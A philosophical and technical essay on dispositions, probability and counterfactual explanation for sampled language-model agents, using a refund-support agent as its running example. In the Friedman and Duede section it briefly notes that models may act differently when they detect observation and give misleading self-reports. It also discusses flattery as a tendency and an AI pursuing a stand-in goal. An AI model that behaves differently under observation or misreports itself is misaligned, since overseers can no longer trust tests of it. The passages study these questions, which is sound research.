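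Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* that the strength of a disposition is separate from how often anyone sees the behaviour. A vase may be strongly disposed to break but never do so, because nobody drops it. A trained dog may sit several times a day, although its disposition to sit on command is weaker than the vase's disposition to break. Suppose the support agent denies 1.9% of disputed refunds, and 5% of its messages are about disputed refunds. It then denies a refund in about one of every 1,050 messages. If a faulty product raises the share of disputes to 20%, denials become four times as common, even though the agent's disposition has not changed. A manager who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that the model had become harsher.

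Kasirzadeh and McGeer also separate strength from *robustness*, the range of conditions in which the behaviour appears. A dog that always sits for its owner but never for anyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a very robust one. Likewise, an agent might be lenient with customers who write in English and strict with those who write in Polish. They add that how strong a disposition must be before we ascribe it depends on our purposes. We may reasonably call a dog aggressive even if it seldom bites, because a small chance of a bite is enough to justify some precautions.

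### Causes that tend without guaranteeing

Anscombe distinguished causing an effect from guaranteeing it, but she said little about how a cause relates to its effect when it doesn't guarantee it. In *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011), Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum argue that a cause tends towards its effect, and that this tendency is a basic relation, stronger than mere possibility and weaker than necessity.

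Mumford and Anjum's main argument is that a cause does not guarantee its effect, because adding something to the cause can prevent the effect. If A guarantees B, then A together with anything else must also guarantee B. For example, being a square guarantees having four sides, so a square painted red still has four sides. Striking a dry match lights it, but striking the same match in a sudden gust of wind may not. They conclude that striking the match did not guarantee the flame even on the calm day, when the match lit. The argument does not depend on chance, so it would apply even if physics were deterministic.

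Critics reply that striking the match is only part of the cause. The whole cause includes the absence of a gust, so adding a gust produces a different cause. Mumford and Anjum answer that the list of such absences has no end, because rain, a lack of oxygen or someone throwing water could also have stopped the flame. The only short way to complete the list is to add "and nothing prevents it", which makes it trivial to say that the cause guarantees the flame.

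The critics' case is stronger for software than for matches. An engineer replaying the support agent can list the conditions behind a denial, from the weights to the random draw, and the list is neither endless nor trivial. But the list guarantees the denial only if the machine keeps running as designed, and someone could unplug it before it produces a token. The argument therefore shows that the causes people ordinarily cite, such as a match being struck or a policy being retrieved, do not guarantee their effects. It does not refute determinism, because a complete prior state of the world includes the person about to unplug the machine.

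Mumford and Anjum picture causes as arrows of different lengths that point towards an effect or away from it. The effect occurs once their total passes a threshold. The support agent's scores are a bit like this, because each is a sum of contributions, and an instruction to check orders can work against an old policy that favours denial. But in the agent, the total sets the probability of an action instead of triggering it at a threshold.

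### Probabilities as dispositions

Some philosophers take probabilities to be dispositions. In the 1950s Karl Popper proposed the propensity theory of probability, on which the probability of an outcome is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce it. He wanted to explain the probability of a single event, especially in quantum physics, where a frequency over many events did not seem to be enough. He attributed the tendency to the whole set-up because a loaded die's chances of landing on each face would change in weaker gravity.

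In 1985, Paul Humphreys published a problem now called Humphreys's paradox. His example used photons and a half-silvered mirror, but the support agent illustrates the problem just as well. Suppose the agent retrieves an old policy in 10% of disputes, and denies half the claims in those disputes and none in the others. The probability that it retrieves the old policy and denies the claim is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is also the total probability of a denial.

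We can also use ordinary probability theory to calculate the probability that the agent retrieved the old policy, given a denial. It is 0.05 / 0.05 = 1. If every probability is a tendency to produce something, this should be the tendency of a denial to produce an earlier retrieval. But a denial cannot affect what has already happened, so the tendency to retrieve the policy should still be 0.1. Multiplying this by the 0.05 probability of a denial gives 0.005 for the probability of both events, which contradicts the 0.05 we calculated earlier. Humphreys concluded that propensities do not obey the standard rules for conditional probability.

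One common reply is that only the complete set-up has propensities. The set-up tends to produce runs that contain both a retrieval and a denial, and the figure of 1 is calculated from those runs. It gives investigators a reason to check the retrieved policy after every denial, but it does not describe a tendency that denials have. This reply seems adequate for software, where the log records the order of events. Accepting it means giving up the simple idea that every conditional probability measures how strongly one event tends to produce another.

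A seeded sampler raises a separate problem, because once we include the generator's position in the set-up, the propensity of a denial on the next request is either 0 or 1. Donald Gillies defends a version of the propensity theory of probability that assigns propensities to repeatable conditions, which tend to produce certain frequencies over many repetitions. This avoids the problem because the conditions can leave out the generator's position, and the agent then has a propensity of about 0.019 to deny a claim. But this version assigns no propensity to any single run.

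### What a dispositional explanation needs

In 1982 Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson defined the causal basis of a "surefire" disposition as what is sufficient, together with the triggering conditions, for the manifestation. For a probabilistic disposition, the basis and the triggering conditions are together sufficient for the *chance* of the manifestation.

On this definition, an explanation that cites a probabilistic disposition does not presuppose a sufficient cause of each manifestation. The scores, context and temperature give escalation a probability of 0.202, and the random draw is not part of the disposition. The explanation also does not presuppose a sufficient cause of the observed rate, because over many requests that chance makes some totals more likely than others but guarantees none of them. The chance itself has to be fixed only if the explanation gives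 a figure. The claim that the agent "sometimes escalates" these disputes requires only that the chance stay within a rough range.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the definition is too strict even for surefire dispositions, because the packed cup has the structure that makes glass fragile but does not break. Its replacement definition requires only that the object's property and the triggering conditions causally explain the behaviour whenever all three are present, so the property and conditions need not guarantee the behaviour.

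Prior and her colleagues also argued that if determinism is true, a glass's fragility must have a causal basis, because something must have been sufficient to cause the breakage. The encyclopedia's answer is that this sufficient cause need not be a property of the glass. For example, the sufficient cause of the seeded agent's denial includes the generator's position, which is not a property of the model.

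### Opium and its dormitive virtue

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a student doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Critics of dispositional explanation say that "the model praised the plan because it tends to flatter" explains just as little.

The student's answer does contain a little information, because it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to, say, tiredness. "The model tends to flatter" also implies that nobody instructed the model to be encouraging and that the plan was not good, but someone has to check both of those things. If the only evidence for the tendency is the praise it is supposed to explain, there is no reason to prefer this explanation to the alternatives.

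Suppose a developer had already given the model 200 bad business plans and it praised 120 of them. She can now cite a tendency that she measured independently, and she could have forecast praise for the next plan with a probability of about 0.6. But she has shown only that the model praises bad business plans. Calling this flattery is a stronger claim, and it is not empty, because it implies further predictions that could turn out to be wrong. A flatterer should also praise bad poems, and should be less generous about a plan that the user describes as a competitor's. If the model praises the competitor's plan just as warmly, it is probably a poor judge of business plans, and "flattery" was the wrong explanation.

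Knowing the causal basis of a disposition can explain more. The morphine in opium acts on particular receptors in the brain, which also explains why a drug that blocks those receptors reverses its effects. Kasirzadeh and McGeer say that many theorists take ascribing a disposition to imply that some such underlying structure exists, even before anyone has found it. David Armstrong went further, arguing that without such a basis we would have no reason to think a rubber band is still elastic when nobody is stretching it. D. H. Mellor replied that this is just the general problem of induction, and that since we assume unobserved objects keep their shape, we can equally assume they keep their dispositions.

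For deployed models, the two positions correspond to different observers. A developer with a saved copy of the weights can confirm that they have not changed since the last test. A customer can rely only on induction from the model's past behaviour, and the provider may have replaced the model since then.

Of the three remedies, new predictions matter most. Repeating an independent measurement on near-identical cases adds little beyond a forecast for more such cases, and doctors used opium sensibly for centuries without knowing its causal basis. Knowing the basis is most valuable for predicting behaviour in untried conditions. Even then, finding it does not automatically remove the problem. If researchers name a pattern of activity the "flattery pattern" only because it appears when a model flatters, citing the pattern explains no more than citing the tendency.

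### Looking inside the model, or watching what it does

People also explain AI behaviour by citing beliefs. They might say, for example, that the agent rejected the claim because it "thought" the refund period was thirty days. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six will say so if asked, hurry at half past five, conclude that there is no point going at seven, and be surprised to find it open then.

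A language model may have no feelings of surprise, so Schwitzgebel suggests a thinner notion of belief that leaves experience out. In this sense, the support agent believes that the refund period is thirty days if it consistently says so, rarely says anything incompatible, and concludes that a purchase made forty days ago falls outside the period. We can check this without looking at its weights. The agent can lapse occasionally and still have the belief, as people can, but an agent that gives a different period whenever a customer rewords the question has no belief about it. Explaining the agent's behaviour by this belief also avoids the dormitive-virtue charge, because the belief is a bundle of dispositions that covers many things the agent would do besides rejecting this one claim.

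In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think that almost any theory of belief and desire will involve internal representations as well as dispositions to act. They consider the evidence for representations strong. In one of their examples, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or explaining the rules. A *probe*, a separate small program, could identify from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

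Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. Coding agents break a large task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour, and they call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One response they consider is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied outputs. This could be true, but unless we can say what behaviour would count against it, the goal is another dormitive virtue, which only renames the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

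Friedman and Duede (2026) make a more basic criticism of internal methods in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that a probe cannot show which mental state it has found. A person can *accept* something for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence while preparing the defence. Acceptance guides action and shows some consistency, just as belief does, so we tell them apart by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and should hold steady when the practical stakes change, while acceptance may not. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might equally be detecting what sounds reasonable or what most experts say.

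Their alternative is to test behaviour across many contexts, varying the weights or standing instructions, the prompts, the tools and the earlier conversation. A good test is a severe one, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Without looking inside the models, the researchers found that both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the issue.

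Friedman and Duede use a case from neuroscience to show that behaviour can also guide the search for mechanisms. Researchers studying weakly electric fish at first used electrical signals that covered the whole fish. They had to watch the fish hunt to realise that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tried those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

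Goldstein and Levinstein were not answering this criticism, but a defender of internal methods could use their point that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, whereas researchers have complete access to a model's internal activity. They can record every number in it, change some of those numbers, and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can therefore apply the test for acceptance inside the model too, by raising the stakes and checking whether the internal state changes or only the output does. Behavioural evidence has a similar problem, since a sincere system and a strategic one can produce the same outputs. Friedman and Duede themselves accept that models may act differently when they detect observation, and that models' self-reports are often misleading.

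Friedman and Duede are right that applying a label such as "belief" or "flattery" requires behavioural evidence from varied contexts. An internal state is the causal basis of flattery only if it helps to explain flattering replies, which nobody can establish without looking at replies. But their argument does not show that behavioural evidence is enough. They concede that a result in one context may not hold in another, and knowledge of the mechanism would help most in judging whether it will.

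### What has the disposition?

"The model tends to deny old claims" could describe the weights, the character that the instructions create, or the whole deployed system, and these can differ. Goldstein and Levinstein treat questions about representation as mainly about the underlying model, and questions about action as mainly about the chatbot built on it. They also consider the idea that each conversation creates a separate agent. An instance playing chess may have the goal of winning, while another instance of the same model, writing a poem, has no such goal.

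The support agent's weights turn a context into scores, which is close to a surefire disposition because this step involves no random draw. The weights alone have no particular chance of denying a claim, and the system has a 0.019 chance of a denial only when someone adds a temperature and a sampler. So a nearly deterministic disposition of one part is part of the causal basis for a probabilistic disposition of the whole.

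Lewis's analysis favours the weights, because it requires an intrinsic property. Yet some dispositions seem to depend on surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick gives the example of a key that can open a certain door but loses that power if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Similarly, the support agent loses its disposition to pay refunds if the company disconnects the payment tool.

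A sensible rule is to assign a disposition to the smallest part of the system that keeps it across settings. If a model flatters users under twenty unrelated sets of instructions, the tendency belongs to the weights. If the flattery stops when the operator deletes "always be encouraging", it belongs to the prompted character. If denials occur only when the search tool returns an old policy, the tendency belongs to the deployed system, and retraining the model would be the wrong fix. The rule is harder to apply when instructions mask a disposition. A model that stays polite under twenty sets of instructions may have a rude tendency that all of them suppress, so failing to observe a tendency is weaker evidence about the weights than observing one.

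### The people behind the disposition

Soh (2023) argues in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* that describing an AI system by its inner character obscures the role of the people who built it and the circumstances in which it operates. The "fundamental attribution error" is psychologists' name for explaining behaviour by character while overlooking the situation. The standard example is Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which 65% of volunteers gave what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Critics have since challenged how Milgram's results were reported and interpreted, but Soh notes that the case for taking situations seriously now has wider support.

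Soh's legal examples include a series of defamation claims over Google's search results. Judges who held that a search company had not published the defamatory material stressed that automated systems had produced the results without human input, while those who held that it could be a publisher stressed that people had designed the systems to produce such results. Soh admits that the facts also differed, because the company had been notified of the material in some cases, but he thinks the choice of description influenced the reasoning. He recommends that anyone who claims their system acted autonomously should have to prove it, and that courts should then identify everyone who shaped its behaviour, including developers and operators.

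Soh does not reject dispositions entirely. He presents the situation as completing the account rather than competing with it, and the best reply builds on this concession. A properly stated disposition already includes a situation, because it is a tendency to behave in a certain way *under certain conditions*. Milgram's result can itself be described as a disposition, shared by many people, to obey an authority in a setting like his. Explaining behaviour by a disposition also does not have to shield a manufacturer from blame. If a lift tends to drop when carrying ten people, that tendency is a reason to question the company that built it.

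This answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one. In ordinary speech people leave the conditions out, and those who read "the model tends to deny valid claims" in an incident report may not ask who left the old policy in the database. Soh's account also needs some revision. He illustrates the fixed character of AI systems with a program that predicts reoffending and always gives the same output for the same inputs. The support agent's output is sampled, so two customers can send identical messages and only one gets a denial. No difference in their circumstances explains this, but the operator's decisions still matter, because the operator chose a temperature of 1 and left denial among the tokens the sampler could pick.

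## Mathematical models of a sampled system and the limits they set

A customer includes her order number in a message about a refund, and the support agent escalates the case to a human. She may want to know whether it would have done so without the number. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would or might have happened if something had been different, and an explanation that cites a cause usually implies one. At temperature zero, anyone can find the answer by sending the message without the number, though small numerical differences on the server could affect the result. At temperature 1, the second run gets a new random draw, so if the agent does something else, the reason may be the missing number or the new draw.

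### Two places to put the chance

Some models put all the randomness in a hidden variable. Simmons, for example, treats a whole reply as a deterministic function of the prompt and a list of random numbers, one for each token. The user sets the prompt but can neither set nor see the numbers. To work out what a different prompt would have produced, we change the prompt and keep the same numbers. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. both published methods of this kind in 2025.

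In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) treats each token as a random draw. The context gives each possible token a probability, and no hidden number determines which one is selected. The first run therefore leaves no random values to reuse when we ask what another prompt might have produced. Instead, we run the model on that prompt as many times as we like and look at the distribution of outcomes. Beckers calls this the *simple semantics*. It requires no access to the sampler, so customers can use it as well as engineers.

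An example with two possible messages and two possible outcomes shows what the choice affects. Suppose the agent escalates 30% of disputes when the message includes an order number and 50% when it does not. The customer included her number, and the agent escalated. In a hidden-variable model, each run is in one of four hidden states before the message arrives. The table shows two ways to divide runs among these states.

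| What the agent will do in this state | Share of runs, model A | Share of runs, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate only if the number is there | 0.3 | 0 |
| Escalate only if the number is missing | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Escalate either way | 0 | 0.3 |
| Escalate in neither case | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both models give the right rates. In model B, for instance, the agent escalates without a number in 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 of runs. But the two models imply opposite answers to the customer's question. Under model A, her run must have been in the first state, so the agent would certainly not have escalated without the number. Under model B, her run was in the third state, so the agent would certainly have escalated anyway. Under Beckers's model, the probability that it would have escalated without the number is 0.5, the ordinary rate for such messages.

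Answers between these extremes are also possible. If a share *a* of runs would escalate either way, any value of *a* from 0 to 0.3 fits the two rates, and the answer to the customer's question is *a* divided by 0.3. More data of the same kind will not help, because each run either has the number or lacks it. The logs show how many runs escalate under each condition, but not how many would escalate under both. They do narrow the answer when both rates are high. If the agent escalated 90% of disputes with a number and 80% without, at least 70% of runs would have to escalate either way. The probability that a run that escalated with the number would also have escalated without it would then be between 0.78 and 0.89.

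A manager deciding whether to ask customers for order numbers doesn't need to choose between these models, because every model gives the same 30% and 50%. The choice affects only the answers to questions about a single run that has already happened.

An engineer who recorded the seed could settle the customer's question by running both messages with the same random numbers. Beckers accepts that this gives a definite answer but doubts its value, because some systems take their seed from the clock. In such a system, the answer to "What if she had left out the number?" could differ from the answer to "What if she had left out the number and written on Wednesday instead of Tuesday?", though the day has nothing to do with refunds. He also says the method is impossible in practice, because a language model keeps no record of its own computation. That objection is weaker, since the software around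 the model can store the seed.

### The Gumbel-max method

Many hidden-variable models fit the same behaviour, so anyone who uses one has to choose it on other grounds. Both research groups chose *Gumbel-max*, which samples by adding noise, as described earlier. At temperature 1 it works as follows.

1. For each candidate token, the software draws a separate number u between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise, −log(−log u). About nine times in ten, the noise lies between −1.1 and 3.
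2. The software adds the noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total.
3. To find the counterfactual, the software computes the scores for the new prompt, adds the *same* noise and picks again. It does this for every later token too, each with its own stored noise.

In the refund example, the scores were 2.5 for lookup, 1.35 for escalate, 1.0 for clarify and −1.0 for deny. If the noise is −0.4, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the totals are 2.1, 2.25, 1.2 and −0.5, so the agent escalates. If nobody stored the noise, the software can instead draw many sets of noise that would each have led to escalation, and apply each set to the new prompt.

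Suppose that rewording the message would have changed the four probabilities from 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 to 0.40, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.11. The agent escalated after the original message. The next table gives the probability of each action after the reworded message on the simple semantics, for a sampler that draws one number between 0 and 1, and for Gumbel-max.

| Action after the reworded message | Simple semantics | Same number on the line | Same Gumbel noise |
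|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalate | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Clarify | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Deny | 0.11 | 0 | 0.05 |

No user could tell the two samplers apart from their outputs, yet they give different results for how the rewording would have changed this run. On the line, the rewording moves escalate's stretch to the left, and many of the numbers that used to fall in it now fall in clarify's stretch, only because clarify comes next in the list. Gumbel-max rules out that switch because it has a property called *counterfactual stability*: another token can replace the original one only if the other token's probability has grown by a larger factor. Escalate's probability grew by a factor of 1.44 and clarify's by 1.41, so clarify cannot replace escalate, but deny can, because its probability grew almost sixfold. Both groups give counterfactual stability as their reason for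 choosing Gumbel-max.

Beckers replies that Gumbel-max does more than enforce stability. In one of his examples, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second one occurs. A different prompt would have made the probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability excludes neither the first nor the third outcome, so he sees no reason to depart from 0.4 and 0.6, but Gumbel-max gives 0.35 and 0.65. Since neither of these outcomes occurred originally, their noise cannot have been very high, so the third outcome's larger rise in score has more effect. Beckers shows that stability can be enforced without hidden noise by removing the outcomes it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

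He also objects that the method replaces the model's sampler with another one while treating the model as unchanged. This objection is weaker for the many engines that already add separate noise to each score. If such an engine stores its noise, the Gumbel-max answer describes what that engine would have done.

### What Beckers proves

Beckers's main theorem states that, for a language model with the chance left in the tokens, the simple semantics is correct for every prompt x* that differs from the actual prompt x:

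P*(Y* = y* | Y = y, X = x, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*)

The left side is the probability that the reply would have been y* had the prompt been x*, given that the actual prompt x produced the reply y. The right side is the ordinary probability of getting y* from x*. The two are equal, so what happened in the actual run makes no difference.

The proof depends on a rule about what we learn from a chance event. If a mechanism produced a certain result from certain inputs, we hold that result fixed in any counterfactual case with the same inputs. If the inputs differ, we learn nothing from that result and use the original probabilities. Every token a language model produces depends on the whole context, including the whole prompt, so changing the prompt changes the inputs to every later step, and we can't hold any result from the actual run fixed.

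Beckers points out that this fails for processes in which each step depends only on the one before it. It also seems to fail for parts of a deployed agent. Suppose the reworded message would have led the support agent to send the same query to the order database. The database's input would have been unchanged, so by the same rule we should hold its answer fixed. Rerunning the entire agent a week later, when the parcel has arrived, would change that answer and give the wrong counterfactual.

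Beckers argues for leaving the chance in the tokens by appealing to how people intend a language model to work, since the theorem does not show that we ought to. The model's designers specify probabilities and don't care which generator supplies the draws, and computer scientists normally interpret programs that use chance in the same way. One consequence of this view is hard to accept. Suppose a program picks one of 1,000 equally likely values, whatever the prompt, and it picks the first. On Beckers's view, had the prompt differed by a comma, the program would have had a one in 1,000 chance of picking the same value. With stability imposed, it would certainly have picked the same value. Those who think a comma could not have mattered will prefer the second answer, but those who think the draw was open until it happened have no reason to.

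Hidden noise is useful even for someone who agrees with Beckers. Suppose a developer runs the agent on pairs of messages to measure how much an order number lowers the escalation rate. With separate noise for each message, the variance of the difference within a pair is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.46. If both messages share their Gumbel noise, the runs divide up as in model B, the two results differ in only 20% of pairs, and the variance falls to 0.16, so she needs about a third as many pairs for the same precision. Sharing the noise doesn't change either escalation rate, so this works whether or not model B correctly describes any single run. Beckers mentions a study by Benz and colleagues that uses shared noise to compare language models with fewer samples.

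Stability makes it harder to explain an output by finding a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different reply, because a stable method favours replies close to the original. The simple semantics has no such bias. It can also be used to check a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. A tester asks the model how it would have answered another question, then asks that question many times and compares the replies with the description.

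### Is a prompt a cause?

Beckers holds that giving a language model an input literally causes it to produce an output. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that, strictly speaking, we cannot talk about causes in a trained model. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and in his view people want an explanation of that function. He adds that software in general is abstract. The same program can run on many computers, and if one of them malfunctions, we blame the computer for departing from the program. The chips contain causes, but the program is not identical to any chip.

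On this view, we explain an output by showing how it depends on the input, without calling the dependence causal. Buijsman finds that a change of input meets the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an intervention once we delete the word "cause" from them. For instance, a new input can affect the output only through the function.

The difficulty is that mathematical dependence can run in both directions. Some tools start from the output a user wants, such as an approved loan, and compute the smallest change to the input that would produce it. Yet we explain a loan's rejection by the application, never the reverse. Buijsman answers that the input has to come first in any running copy of the model. This gives the explanations their direction, but only by relying on the causal order of the machines that he wanted to leave out.

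His view works best for facts that no machine could change. Suppose a disease is more common in women than in men. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, outside special cases, any test that estimates each person's risk of having it must have at least one of three faults: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, it gives healthy people of one sex a higher average estimate, or it gives people with the disease a higher average estimate if they are of one sex. This theorem explains why a developer's model is unfair by at least one of these measures however she trains it, and the order in which the computer executes its instructions is irrelevant.

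Much of the disagreement between Beckers and Buijsman arises because they are explaining different things. Beckers is right that when a message reaches a server at a particular time and a reply follows, this is as causal as anything else that happens in a machine. Buijsman is right that the weights, considered as a function, assign a probability of 0.019 to a denial in the same timeless way that squaring assigns 9 to 3. The function alone cannot explain why the agent denied one particular claim, because the denial also depended on a random draw. To find out what difference the order number made, both would recommend changing the input and looking at the output.

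### Predicting an agent in new conditions

So far the question has been about other prompts that someone could try. Often nobody can try the new conditions in advance, and an observer has to infer what a system will do from what it has done elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much such an observer can know for certain. They make four main assumptions:

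- The agent behaves as if it had a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what.
- It chooses the action that it expects, on those beliefs, to have the best result.
- Its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where people have observed it.
- The observer has seen the results of every available action there, measured by the same standard of success that the agent uses.

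Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. Only types 1 and 4 naturally have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment 0 helps types 3 and 4, while treatment 1 helps types 1, 2 and 4. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the level of types 1 and 4.

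Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that both reproduce all the existing data. In the first, treatment 1 would help 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would help 20%, so an AI that believes this model will choose treatment 1. In the second, the figures are 40% and 80%, so an AI that believes it will choose treatment 0. The models can give different figures because nobody has seen patients of types 2, 3 and 5 with that blood pressure.

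The proof of the general result assumes the least favourable outcomes for the unobserved cases. Suppose we want to show that the AI will not choose treatment 0. Patients who already have the relevant blood pressure and do well on treatment 1 make up 40% of the total, so treatment 1 helps at least 40%. Treatment 0 helps at least 20%, but it might also help all of the 60% whose response to it is unknown, for a total of 80%. The worst-case advantage of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Since this is negative, we cannot rule out the AI choosing treatment 0. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives −0.8, so we cannot rule out treatment 1 either.

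The observer can predict more if the new conditions were already common. Suppose 90% of patients naturally had that blood pressure, and those among them who did well on treatment 1 made up 70% of all patients, against 30% for treatment 0. The worst case would then be 0.7 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3, and an agent that meets the assumptions could not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition is exact, meaning that whenever the worst case is not positive, some world model fits the data and makes the agent prefer the other action. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. If we know only that the blood pressure mechanism will change, but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action.

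The same reasoning applies to the support agent. A company may have watched it deal with many customers who chose to give an order number. If the company then makes the number compulsory, the agent will also deal with customers who would not have given one, and its behaviour with those who chose to may not show how it will treat the others.

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell if an agent intends to be fair, meaning that it expects the same result for a person whatever group the person belongs to. Behaviour alone can never show that an agent does not intend to be fair. It also cannot show that the agent is close to fair, because the gap between the results the agent expects for the same person in different groups could always lie anywhere in a range as wide as the whole scale of success.

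Relaxing the assumptions mostly makes prediction harder. If the medical AI's beliefs about the observed environment may be off by up to 10 percentage points in total, the two worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues a stand-in for health that agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure is good, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the AI's goal relates to the doctors' measure, both fall to −1 and the data are useless for prediction.

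None of this depends on random sampling, so the observer would have the same problem if the medical AI were deterministic. But the theorems concern guarantees that hold for *every* world model that fits the data, regardless of how plausible each model is. An observer with good reason to think one of those models implausible can still make a forecast that will usually be right. It is also doubtful that a language model consistently chooses what it expects to have the best result. Researchers with access to the weights have other evidence, and a trial of the second drug with a few patients would help more than a longer record that doesn't include that drug.

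### How long a complete explanation has to be

An observer who had a complete explanation of the system would not face this problem. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that for most useful systems such an explanation would be too long to understand. They claim that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the system performs well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. They require only that an understandable explanation be short, and do not try to define understanding.

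To measure complexity, they use the length of the shortest program that prints a given reply when it receives the prompt, known as the conditional *Kolmogorov complexity* and written C(y | x). A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them all. The theorem says that for any prompt x and reply y,

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives this reply, |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, L is the largest number of bits needed for a character, and c is the same constant for all systems. The first term is small when Q(y | x) is high, which is how Suzuki and Wang measure good performance.

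The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that prints the reply. The explanation fixes the probability of every possible reply, so we can lay the replies end to end on a line from 0 to 1, as the sampler does with tokens, and identify one by writing enough digits of a number inside its stretch. A likely reply has a wide stretch and needs few digits, roughly −log Q(y | x). The explanation, these digits and a fixed decoder make up the program, which cannot be shorter than the shortest program that prints the reply. If the shortest program has 10,000 bits and the digits take up 2,000, the explanation must be at least about 8,000 bits long, ignoring the constant, or some 1,100 characters of plain English text.

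Random variation does not make the explanation longer. A record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin usually has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but identifying it among all the possible records also takes 1,000 bits, so the explanation doesn't have to supply any more. "Each toss is heads with probability one half" is a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang show this more generally by replacing complexity with entropy, the standard measure of average unpredictability. The inequality then implies nothing about the explanation's length. An explanation gets longer when it has to describe patterns, such as the rules of grammar and the facts about refunds that a good reply has to respect.

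The theorem has less practical reach than Suzuki and Wang suggest. A program can always print a reply by containing a copy of it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of the reply. For a single reply, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the reply itself, which people can read without trouble. A stronger bound would require treating thousands of exchanges as one long output and showing that this output is complex enough. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Suzuki and Wang admit that the complexity of real tasks is a hypothesis. Their evidence is that nobody could generate good text before large models.

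For any model with published weights, the weights and code are already a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A small model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, has 28 billion bits. This makes the explanation too long to read in practice, but doesn't rule out a shorter one. The theorem also doesn't rule out partial explanations, such as the earlier one that traced denials to an old policy.

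### Determined, but with no shortcut

Suzuki and Wang measure the length of an explanation but not the time needed to use it. A short, complete description can still be useless for prediction if working out its consequences takes as long as the process itself.

Some deterministic processes can be predicted without running them. The toy random number generator described earlier repeats itself every sixteen steps, and a million is a multiple of sixteen, so if it starts from 7, it will be at 7 again after a million steps. No one knows a comparable shortcut for a language model's reply. The model can't score candidates for the 300th token until the 299th has been chosen. An engineer who predicts a reply by running a private copy still has to do the whole computation.

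An argument in the spirit of Alan Turing's work on computability in the 1930s shows that no shortcut can predict every program. Suppose a predictor takes any program and its input and computes, much faster than the program would, whether the program will approve or deny a refund. A programmer can then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The predictor is wrong about this program, even though both are deterministic.

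The argument fails if the predictor is slow, because the contrary program then runs out of time before it gets an answer. For programs with a time limit, such as an agent with a maximum reply length, a predictor can always be right by running them to the end, but it cannot be right about all of them in much less time than they take to run. This does not prove that a given model has no shortcut, because few companies build agents to do the opposite of what is predicted. Even a perfect shortcut would need the right inputs, and for a deployed agent these include messages that customers have not yet written.

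Rates are easier to predict, as the earlier example of 1,000 identical requests showed, but calculating one exactly is often impractical. Suzuki and Wang prove that the probability of each possible reply can be computed to any precision. It is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. But a denial can be worded in so many ways that nobody could add up all their probabilities, so a tester has to estimate the rate of denials by running the agent many times and counting them.

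## Experiments that repeat the same input

Counting outcomes over many runs measures how often each one occurs, but it does not show where the variation comes from. A tester can identify the sources by removing them one at a time, starting with the random draw. At temperature zero there is no draw, so if the draw were the only source of variation, every repetition of a request would produce the same text.

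### A thousand runs at temperature zero

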